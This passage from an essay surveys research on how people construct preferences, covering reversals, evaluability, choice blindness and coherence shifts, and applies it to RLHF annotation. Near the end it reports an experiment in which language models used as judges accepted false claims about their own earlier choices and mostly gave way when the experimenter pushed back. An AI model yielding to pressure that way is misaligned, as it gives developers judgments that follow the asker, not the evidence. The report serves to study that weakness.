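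People in this experiment reversed their preferences 40 to 50% of the time. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Nearly two thirds came from setting too high a price on the $ bet, meaning a price higher than the same person's choices imply. Slovic warns that calling these prices "too high" does not imply that choices show true preferences and prices are biased. RLHF collects choices, and the experiment gives no reason to think that choosing reveals what people want any better than pricing does.

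### Economists try to get rid of it

Economists had good reason to hope the effect was a mistake, since their theories assume that people have one ranking and act on it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics, including that people could behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted even though they paid for performance, controlled for order and for the money people had already won, let participants say they were indifferent, checked for bargaining, and had economists run the sessions.

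In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increased the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average. The same year, Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant and found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

Markets had more effect on preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions with feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round. Slovic's review credits this work, and an earlier experiment by Chu and Chu, with finally eradicating them under repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) more cautiously credit Cox and Grether with making reversals less frequent.

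The people in these markets may have discovered what the bets were worth to them, or they may have learned only that inconsistency costs money and adjusted their prices to match their choices. Annotators get no feedback and lose no money by being inconsistent, so they learn neither.

### Different questions give features different weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation was that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supported this. Across 49 pairs of bets, changing the amounts people could lose affected only their choices, and changing the amounts they could win affected only their prices.

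Slovic and colleagues later generalized the idea as *compatibility*, meaning that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar amounts count for more in pricing. When the prizes were nonmonetary, such as a week's pass to the movies, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so more than half of the effect remained and needs another explanation.

In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* proposed a broader account, called *contingent weighting*, in which the weights people put on an option's features depend on the kind of answer they have to give. The feature people regard as most important gets more weight when they choose between two options than when they match them. Matching means filling in a missing number to make the options equally good. In one problem, 67% of people choosing between two highway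 safety programs picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people matched the same programs, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

Suppose an annotator would score the two replies about the diagnosis, giving reply A 9 for information and 3 for comfort, and reply B 5 for information and 8 for comfort. If both features count equally, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If information counts for 60% and comfort for 40%, A wins by 6.6 to 6.2. She reads both replies the same way each time, but a modest change in the weights reverses the result.

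Tversky and colleagues suggest that choosing favors the most important feature because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give, to oneself or anyone else, while an exact trade-off between lives and dollars is hard to work out and harder to defend. People seem to look for such reasons even when they have just judged two options equally attractive. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked people how many male patients one medical project would have to save to be as attractive as another that saved 100 women. Between 88% and 95% gave answers that valued men and women equally. When the same people later had to choose between projects they had matched, over 80% chose to help the women.

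That result matters for any labeling form without a tie option. Random clicks would have split evenly, but four fifths of these people made the same choice. A reward model trained on such choices would learn a clear preference for saving women, which most of these people had disclaimed an hour or a page earlier. The experiment can't show whether matching hid a preference they really had or being made to choose led them to look for a tiebreaker.

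### One at a time or side by side

People may rank options differently depending on whether they see them together or separately, even when they give the same kind of answer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new offered more on average.

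Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A person who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it by the cover, while seeing a second lets her compare the number of entries. The *evaluability hypothesis* generalizes this: when people see options side by side, they give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, relative to features that are easy to judge alone.

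He then used the hypothesis to predict a reversal. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. The students attended the same university as the candidates and said they understood the grades much better than the program counts. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the other. The gap between the side-by-side offers could have been chance, but the change between the two conditions was too large for that.

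The same pattern appears with fairness. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews a 1992 experiment on settling a dispute with a neighbor. When people compared two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

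### What this predicts for two texts

None of these experiments asked people to compare two passages of prose, so applying their results to annotators is an extrapolation, though the theories do make predictions for this case. Researchers have since directly compared ratings with rankings of AI responses.

Contingent weighting predicts that an annotator choosing between two replies will favor the one that does better on the quality she thinks most important, more than her scores for the same replies would suggest. If she puts accuracy first, a small advantage in accuracy may outweigh a large advantage in warmth, whereas if she puts kindness first, choosing should favor reply B. The theory can't predict which reply choosing will favor until we know which quality she puts first, and labeling instructions that list truthfulness at the top could easily determine that. Asking her to mark how strongly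 she prefers a reply shouldn't reduce the effect much. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, a 1993 paper by Fischer and Hawkins, found that judgments of strength of preference favored the most important feature, as choices did, while ratings fell between choices and matching.

The evaluability hypothesis predicts instead that reply A should do better beside reply B than when people judge it alone. Someone without medical training who reads only A can't easily tell whether it covers the treatments thoroughly, but she will notice if it is cold. Seeing B as well makes it obvious how much information A contains. Since the annotator picked B despite this, B would probably do at least as well with people who saw only one reply. Had she picked A, the developer would have less reason to expect A to do as well with them. This matters because a chatbot's user normally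 gets one reply, while RLHF learns from pairs. The difference between the two kinds of judgment should be smaller for annotators who have read hundreds of such answers, because Hsee and colleagues trace the difficulty of judging an option alone to not knowing what is average, best or worst.

Extra material may also help an option more when people compare it with another than when they judge it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, while people who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found something similar with résumés and product bundles. People add up the good points when they compare two bundles but average them when they see one, so a mildly impressive job lowers the value of a strong résumé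 read alone. By analogy, a fourth paragraph of mildly useful advice could help a reply win a comparison but make it worse for the person who receives only that reply.

The two theories can also conflict. An annotator may think kindness matters most and also find coldness easy to spot in a single reply. Contingent weighting then predicts that choosing between replies will give kindness more weight, while evaluability predicts that seeing them together will give it less relative weight. Only an experiment with such replies could show which effect is larger.

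The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A*, that neither comparing options nor judging them one at a time is reliable. Comparing gives people more information, but it can lead them to give too much weight to a difference that barely affects anyone's experience. Manipulators can exploit either format. Sunstein thinks the right format depends on the purpose. For a chatbot, that might mean using comparisons to catch factual errors and single replies to judge tone.

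### What exists before the question

In a passage that Slovic quotes, Tversky and Richard Thaler compared views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best, because people often construct their preferences.

He limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. Some of the evidence doesn't involve gambles. When Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. The experiments give no reason to think that people work out a familiar preference, such as tea over coffee, each time they choose.

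Baruch Fischhoff's "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?" (1991) treats its title question as a matter of degree. At one end, people have *articulated values*: they already have an answer to almost any question, provided someone asks it properly. At the other end, they have only a few *basic values* and must derive everything else from them when asked. Between these ends, people have stable but partial views. Fischhoff expected articulated values where people know the topic well, have felt the consequences of their choices, and can answer in a single role. Annotators often meet none of these conditions. An annotator comparing replies about a diagnosis may never have received one like it, will not live with the result, and has to think as herself, as the user and as the developer's agent. On Fischhoff's account, she probably has a basic value, being helpful, and has to derive the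 rest.

Plott tried and failed to make the reversals go away in 1979. In 1996 he proposed a rival view, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. On this view, people's first answers are impulsive and their later ones increasingly consistent. His best evidence is the market experiments, in which people repeatedly trade goods with money values and see after each round what their last decision cost them. Annotators get practice, but not the feedback that Plott's hypothesis requires.

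Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar whose own experiments had helped establish the constructive view, argued in 2008 that his field had taken it too far. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on context and may stay dormant until they encounter the right product. Someone who has never used a certain kind of device may like it at once, for reasons unrelated to how the choice was presented. Simonson also points out that experimenters pick options close in value so that context can change the choice, which makes context look more powerful than it generally is. The casino bets, for example, had equal expected values by design. His evidence concerns consumer products that people use themselves. An annotator might have an inherent dislike of being lectured, but it is less clear that anyone has an inherent preference about how to console strangers.

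Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues make a stronger claim than Slovic's in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2020). They offered 240 people choices between a gamble and various sums of cash, and found that attitudes to risk changed with the spacing of the sums. With unevenly spaced sums, people counted as cautious about unlikely gains only 31% of the time. With evenly spaced sums, they counted as cautious about gains, likely or not, 87% of the time. Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct risk preferences "on the fly". But the scoring could explain some of the reversal, because it can classify the same preference differently depending on the list. They estimated what a gamble was worth to a person as the midpoint between the largest sum she refused and the smallest she accepted. For example, someone might always value a 1% chance of £400 at £3, below its expected value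 of £4. On the uneven list she refuses £2.70 and accepts £7.30, so her midpoint is £5 and she counts as a risk-taker. On the even list she refuses £2.80 and accepts £4, so her midpoint is £3.40 and she counts as cautious.

### What a reversal leaves standing

A genuine reversal shows that people's answers depend on how they are asked, but they can still have goals. Everyone in the casino presumably wanted to win chips with as little risk as possible. Many of them seem not to have settled how much certainty to give up for how much money. The mathematical psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic cites, describes people as solving problems with many goals that have no common measure, which is close to what philosophers mean by an undecided end.

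In the third of the 1971 experiments, fourteen students played for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and were encouraged to correct anything that didn't reflect how they felt. Eleven still reversed, and Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed them and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter demonstrated a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable by the student's own answers, that leaves him with less than he started with. The other two refused to change anything.

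In one interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a nearly certain 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 all three times. Yet he had also priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safer bet at 400. His answers were consistent within each method, but the two methods gave opposite rankings. He lost 149 points in one round of the money pump and conceded that his answers did not fit together. But he thought that lowering his price for the long shot would misstate what it was worth to him. When Lichtenstein asked which bet he would be happier playing, he still named the safer one because it made him "a sure winner", though he had no price for that certainty.

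## What happens to a preference after the question has been answered

If choosing reply B settled an annotator's view of what helping involves, that view should last, whereas a passing effect of how the developer asked should wear off. Researchers can therefore learn something about an answer by going back to the person later. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s, mostly with consumer goods, vacations and imaginary job offers. Some of the changes in preference they found lasted for years, and others disappeared within fifteen minutes.

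### Liking something more after choosing it

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they rated the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the *spreading of alternatives*. In both Leon Festinger's and Daryl Bem's explanations of it, the choice changes the preference. Festinger attributed it to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up whatever was good about the rejected option, which people relieve by thinking less of that option. Bem proposed that people learn what they like partly by watching what they choose.

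Dozens of studies repeated Brehm's result before Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that his design can produce a spread when nobody's liking has changed. Suppose two people both rate each of two art prints 6 out of 10. One actually likes the first print two points more, and the other likes the second two points more, but their ratings were too imprecise to show it. Each chooses the print she likes better, then rates both again. If the errors in the second ratings average out over many such people, the chosen print will come out two points ahead. The experimenter records a spread of two points, even though the choice only revealed preferences that the first ratings had missed.

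Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The children seemed to like three things equally. They chose one (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and the third (C). They took B only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting B had made them like it less. But three of the six possible rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only one of those three puts B above C. Children whose preferences never changed would therefore take B about a third of the time.

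They also offered a general proof. Suppose a person's first ratings put A ahead of B by a gap D.

1. If preferences are stable, the gap should average D again in the second ratings.
2. People who choose A like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. So the second gap averages more than D among those who choose A and less than D among those who choose B.
3. For people who choose A, the spread is the second gap minus D. For people who choose B, it is D minus the second gap. Both are positive on average, so the experiment finds a spread.

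Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, constructed a model that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions but can produce a negative spread, which shows that the theorem is false as stated. The first step fails because, when one item starts out ahead, part of its lead is often luck, so the gap tends to shrink on a second rating even if preferences are stable. The theorem holds when the two items start with equal ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that Brehm's design is flawed, since an experiment meant to detect change should find none in people who haven't changed.

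To measure how much of the spread came from choosing, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, which had not yet chosen. That difference could easily have been chance. In a second study, 100 people knew they would get the print they picked, and the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

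A stricter test uses choices that can't reveal an existing preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick the left or right one. But the screen showed only nonsense symbols. Afterwards the computer displayed two destinations and marked the one each person had supposedly chosen. People then rated those destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" ones stayed the same. In two other groups, 39 people in all, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change.

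*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies whose designs avoid Chen and Risen's problem, covering 2,191 people. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no evidence of a change when people had to compare the items directly.

The blind choices are relevant to annotation because an annotator with no view about two replies might click at random. She might click B, see that she has chosen it, and come to prefer it. If the developer shows her the same pair an hour later and she picks B again, that doesn't prove she preferred B the first time.

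### How long the liking lasts

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate the same destinations again two and a half to three years later. Those who had chosen between two equally rated destinations still rated the chosen one higher than they had at the start. Those whose choice a computer had made showed no such change. But only 18 of the original 39 people came back, nine from each group, so the evidence that the effect lasts years is weak. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that people's liking for smells also stayed changed a week after a difficult choice. The change appeared even when people chose before smelling anything, so their choices could not have reflected any liking for the smells.

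The lasting effect in these experiments was a liking for a particular thing. Someone who picks Greece over Thailand and then likes Greece more may be no clearer about what she wants from a vacation. Similarly, an annotator could grow fond of reply B without forming any view about how to help frightened people. If she has specified her end, we should expect her to weigh comfort against information differently than before, even in replies she has never seen.

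### Job offers and the weight of a short commute

Experiments on job choice come closer to measuring this. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate how desirable various job features were and how much each mattered, before they saw any offers. The students then considered two offers. Splendor had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 below the industry average of $40,000 and gave little vacation. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave more vacation, but had a 40-minute commute and a cubicle.

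The experimenters put one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and swapped the locations for half the students. Location decided most of the choices. 92% chose Splendor when it had the good location, and 72% chose Bonnie's Best when it did. When students rated the original features again, their ratings had moved to support their choice. Those who had chosen Splendor rated its advantages higher and its rival's lower, and gave more importance to the office and the commute. Their ratings changed even though nearby restaurants don't make a cubicle any more or less pleasant to work in. Simon and colleagues call such changes *coherence shifts*.

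Shifts like these can begin before people decide, so they are not just excuses made up afterward. In a second experiment, another 80 students were told that a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs and that they should hold off deciding. Those leaning towards Bonnie's Best shifted their ratings in its favor before committing to it. Those leaning towards Splendor moved the same way, but by too little to rule out chance.

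Simon and colleagues explain the shifts by *constraint satisfaction*, a process in which a person's views of the features influence which option she leans towards, and that leaning in turn changes her views of the features, until the two agree. Richardson recommends a similar mutual adjustment, but in his account an annotator who came to give comfort more importance would then have a standard she could use again.

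The students' preferences mostly didn't last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 28 students and tested them again a week later. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students' ratings favored the job they would choose by an average of 0.41 points at the start, 0.95 at the moment of decision and 0.10 a week later. The last figure was not reliably different from the first. The researchers then tested 82 students on two pairs of jobs, with a delay of 10 to 15 minutes. Ratings returned to about their starting level in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, which the researchers could not clearly explain.

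A longer follow-up gives stronger evidence against specification. Simon and Spiller, in *The Elasticity of Preferences* (2016), had people repeat the same task six to eight weeks later. By then their ratings had returned to near their original levels, and they shifted again to support whichever job people chose the second time. If annotators behave like this, one could choose reply B in October because comfort matters most and reply A in December because information does, and feel confident both times.

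The results from these students may not generalize. The jobs were imaginary, and in the 2008 experiments coherence shifts strengthened existing leanings but did not reverse them. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to a person, as when first-time parents shop for a stroller, or when the person keeps returning to the decision. They expect shifts to fade when people lose interest in a decision after making it, and give grading exams as an example. An annotator working through a queue of comparisons is in much the same position, although she might keep thinking of a message about a dying parent.

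Some re-evaluation outlasts the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to rate snacks on a 100-point scale before and after choosing between pairs. Two thirds of them also rated both snacks while choosing. In those ratings, the chosen snack gained 4.0 points relative to the other in one version of the task and 6.5 in another. About two points of that gain remained in the ratings made afterwards. In about a fifth of difficult choices, people appeared to change their minds, choosing the snack they had first rated lower and afterwards rating it higher. Inconsistencies that looked like errors in rating or choosing were less common. Some people seem to have learned something about what they liked by choosing, at least for the rest of the session.

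### Learning from difficult choices

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, asked what kind of experience makes preferences settle. They used unpleasant noises because nobody would already have preferences about them. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. The 84 participants began in one of four ways: reading descriptions of noises, hearing them, making easy choices in which one noise was clearly the better option, or making hard choices between comfort and points. Everyone then made 45 choices between new noises, and then rated those noises. The researchers counted a choice as a violation if the participant later rated the chosen noise below the alternative.

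The groups did not differ reliably in their total number of violations. But people who had started with hard choices showed no reliable trend in consistency, while the other three groups became more consistent as they went along. Hoeffler and Ariely interpret this as a sign that hard trade-offs had already stabilized the first group's preferences. Those who had started with easy choices expressed much stronger preferences in the later task than those who had started with hard ones, but were no more consistent. Easy comparisons may therefore make annotators confident without giving them a stable standard for judging replies that are closer.

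In another of their studies, 182 students saw pairs of products, and half of the students had to choose between them. Those who chose gave somewhat narrower ranges when asked how much each feature should count, although the difference was marginal. In a third study, 39 students made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices went against their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would go against the ratings about two thirds of the time if there were no ties, so the students began only a little better than chance. The improvement is hard to interpret because the later choices were closer in time to the final ratings, so preferences that were merely drifting would produce the same pattern.

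These experiments are still the best support here for the idea that deciding can settle a preference. When people face a real trade-off, they seem to work out how much each feature matters to them and then apply that judgment more consistently. Someone who specifies an end does the same. But people can also become consistent after starting from an arbitrary point.

### A price that starts from a random number

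In 2003, the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called *coherent arbitrariness*, in which an irrelevant number influences the first price a person puts on something, and her later prices stay consistent with that one. Johansson, Hall and Chater give the best-known example in *Preference Change Through Choice* (2011). Thinking about the digits of their social security numbers leads people to start from very different prices when deciding what they would pay for a bottle of wine.

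Suppose one shopper's number ends in 15 and another's ends in 85. The first offers $12 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $18 for a better one, and the second offers $40 and $60. Both would pay 50% more for the better wine, and both would buy less if prices rose. A researcher who studied either shopper alone would find orderly tastes. The researcher would have to compare many shoppers to see that those with high numbers offer more.

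The hardest case for the view that a lasting judgment is a specification is a judgment that depends on which item an annotator saw first. An annotator whose first item was a reply that buried a simple answer in six paragraphs might mark down long replies from then on. A colleague whose first item was a curt refusal might favor long replies just as persistently. Both would agree with their own earlier judgments when retested, and both could give a reason, but the order of the queue would have determined which reason each of them had.

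Later experiments cast doubt on how strong the effect is. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the original experiments and found a much smaller effect than was first reported. These results make it less likely that an arbitrary number can shift an annotator's standards far. But even a small arbitrary influence can persist, and checking a person's answers against each other won't reveal it. Simon and colleagues also cite the 2003 results as a sign that constructed preferences tend to be limited in scope. If so, an annotator's arbitrary standard for long replies might not carry over to anything else.

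### Defending a choice one never made

Asking people for their reasons might seem to separate the arbitrary standards from the others. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed why it often won't. They held up two photographs of faces and asked people which one they found more attractive. Using a magician's trick, they sometimes handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice. They explained the choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the face now in their hand had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. (Others have since tried the same kind of switch on annotators.)

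In Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), participants detected no more than a third of the switches. When they saw the same pairs again, they more often chose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it more attractive when they saw it alone at the end of the experiment. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this, because the first choice was evidence that people preferred the other face.

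Similar changes occur with opinions that people presumably care about more. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people who came to believe they had given different political answers could change their attitudes to match. They attribute the lasting change partly to the arguments people invented for those answers. The effect doesn't always last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study of faces in Singapore, replicated choice blindness but found no difference in attractiveness ratings two weeks later.

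Some of these people may have adopted a real standard while explaining themselves, as an annotator might after an arbitrary click. But their first choice isn't evidence of that standard, because it went the other way.

### What else would have to be shown

A specification has to last long enough to guide later cases, but an annotator may still revise hers for a reason. For example, she revises it if she switches to reply A because a nurse told her that families often regret not asking sooner. By contrast, the students who re-weighed salary and commute for each new choice seem never to have had a specification.

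A lasting preference isn't enough to show that an annotator specified an end, because preferences that were already settled before the question also last, and so can the effects of a random number or a switched photograph. A researcher would also need evidence about what came before her answer, what she based it on and where she later applied it.

An experiment could collect much of this. The researcher would first vary the order of the replies and the items shown before them, to find annotators with no settled preference about messages like the one about the diagnosis. Each would then work through one case and give a reason. A week later, the researcher would check whether the annotator applied that reason to new messages with new replies. An annotator who had merely grown fond of reply B would have no reason to treat the new messages differently from before.

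The researcher would also have to assign the first case at random. Half the annotators could start with a user who was grateful for comfort, and half with a user who was angry at not getting the figures. If the two groups still held opposite standards a week later, the first case would have largely determined those standards. That would not prove the standards arbitrary, because a case can contain relevant information about helping, whereas a social security number contains none about the price of wine. So the researcher would tell the annotators which case they had started with, show them the other one, and ask them to judge again. Some might change their minds after seeing the other user's experience. Others might keep their standard and explain why the other case didn't count against it, and they would have the best claim to have specified what they mean by help.

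## Experiments with people who judge AI responses

Most of the evidence so far comes from gambles, job offers and vacations. Four sets of experiments come closer to what annotators do. Two used replies written by language models. The other two used a driving game and a bargaining game. These games are less like annotation, but they let the researchers set people's goals or tell only some people that an AI would learn from their answers.

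### Showing annotators the reply they rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the choice-blindness trick on AI replies. Fifty people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, each read 20 short exchanges and picked the better of two replies. The exchanges came from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the reply was the one the person had rejected. The page had no A or B label and left out the other reply, so people could catch the swap only by remembering what they had picked.

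People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people made all 18 objections. Nine more said nothing at the time but described the trick in a final questionnaire.

Language models sorted the reasons that people typed, and Wu reports checking the results by hand. The reasons for the 182 unnoticed swaps were of three kinds:

- In 69 cases, the reason described the reply the person had really chosen. Wu calls this *recall*. One person praised a reply for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of her choice but not of the text on the page.
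- In 42 cases, the reason described the substitute, which Wu calls *accepted*. For example, someone had picked a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".
- In 71 cases, the reason was *generic* and could have been about either reply, such as "Good response. I like it".

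### What an unnoticed swap leaves open

Wu takes the result as a sign that annotators construct preferences during the task without being able to detect it. But an annotator can have a prior preference and still fail to notice a swap. To object, she has to reread a text she thinks she has already read, remember which of two short replies she chose, trust her memory over the screen, and tell whoever is paying her. Wu admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%, and people who depend on such ratings may not want to dispute what the form shows. An annotator who had worked on a cancer ward for ten years could prefer reply B for reasons she has held all that time and still miss the swap after reading a dozen other pairs.

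The recall cases suggest that this often happened. People explained their real choice while looking at the wrong reply, presumably because many of them did not reread the page. In 87 of the 200 trials, people either objected or described the reply they had chosen, about twice as many as the 42 in which they defended the substitute. These results count against treating most of the original clicks as non-attitudes, although someone can also remember a text she picked at random. They do not distinguish a settled preference from one formed during reading, since either would have existed before the swap.

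Even the 42 accepted cases don't prove that people had no preference. Someone can honestly praise a reply's clear list of steps and still have liked the other reply better. Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again, but Wu did not repeat the choice between replies, so the experiment can't show whether defending the substitute changed anyone's mind.

The swaps that people accepted make annotators' written reasons as doubtful as the reasons people gave for switched faces. In about a fifth of the swaps, people gave a specific reason for the opposite of their choice.

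Some of the choices may have been close to random. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, where random choice would give 50%. But agreement can also be low when people have firm views that differ, and nobody asked these participants how strongly they felt.

Nor is 91% an error rate for training data. An ordinary labeling form records the choice when the annotator clicks, before anyone could swap anything. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and keep quiet "produce the same corrupted training signal" as people who don't notice. That would be true only if the developer stored the swapped reply as the annotator's choice. Wu acknowledges that standard annotation doesn't require written reasons and that professional platforms often keep both replies on screen. (In a separate set of experiments, Wu flipped labels deliberately to see what reward models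 would learn from them.)

The result matters more to a developer who asks annotators to check stored choices. Software sometimes scrambles labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, where correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. If a similar bug affected human comparisons, annotators asked to check their stored choices would probably miss most of the wrong labels.

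Wu also tested fifteen language models of the kind developers use in place of annotators, calmly and falsely telling each one that it had preferred the other reply. With the model's original reasoning still in the conversation, nine of the fifteen accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. Wu then repeated the test with models that had given a choice without reasoning. Four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often, and for one, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected nearly every false statement in both tests. Some models therefore seem to need a written record to notice the error, and Wu's human participants had no such record.

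Models that resisted the false statement usually gave in when Wu openly disagreed with them. When Wu told them that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the median acceptance rate across the thirteen properly tested models was 91.4%. A developer who replaces annotators with models can't assume that the judgments won't depend on how someone asks for them.

### Scores and choices for the same replies

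Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between bets and also price them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made a similar comparison with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 500 pairs of answers, and for each pair they picked one or called them equal. Another 13 workers scored the same 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three of them. They then used the scores to determine which answer in each pair scored higher.

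The scores and the direct choices disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that did the same task, but the detailed results have these two figures the other way round.) The full breakdown for people, in percentages of all pairs, shows what kind of disagreement it was:

| | Chosen as equal | Answer 1 chosen | Answer 2 chosen |
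|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In most of the disagreements, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. This happened on 45.0% of the pairs, while the two methods picked opposite winners on only 14.2%. Ties are likely on a seven-point scale, especially when about 80% of the answers score above 4. Two answers can both deserve a 6 even if anyone who saw them side by side would prefer one.

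Even so, the two methods agreed poorly. They matched on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given the overall shares of ties and wins. Where both picked a winner, they picked opposite ones about a third of the time.

One group of workers gave the scores and another made the choices, so ordinary disagreement between people could produce much of the mismatch. No annotator is known to have reversed a preference, whereas in Las Vegas the same players chose one bet and priced the other higher.

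Bansal and colleagues also measured that disagreement. They compared one worker's choice with the combined choice of three others who had used the same method, counting a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as one half. Agreement averaged 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so people using different methods agreed about as often as people using the same method. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the verdict of three people should be steadier than one person's vote. The comparison may therefore hide some disagreement caused by the change of method, but we can't tell how much from the headline figure of roughly 60%.

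A third method has the same problem. Bansal and colleagues also had people score both answers side by side, each from 1 to 7. The winner by these scores differed from the winner by the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since the scale was the same, the difference might come from seeing the answers together, as Hsee's evaluability hypothesis would predict, but it might also come from asking again.

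The researchers asked some workers to explain their judgments. In one example, the people choosing between two answers favored the denser one and found the other dull, while the people scoring answers separately marked the dense one down heavily and gave the other an average score. The two groups seem to have weighed density differently. However, the paper's summary describes the opposite tendency: people score dense answers higher and go by accuracy when they compare. A handful of explanations can't establish which tendency is more common, and Wu's experiment gives reason to be careful with explanations.

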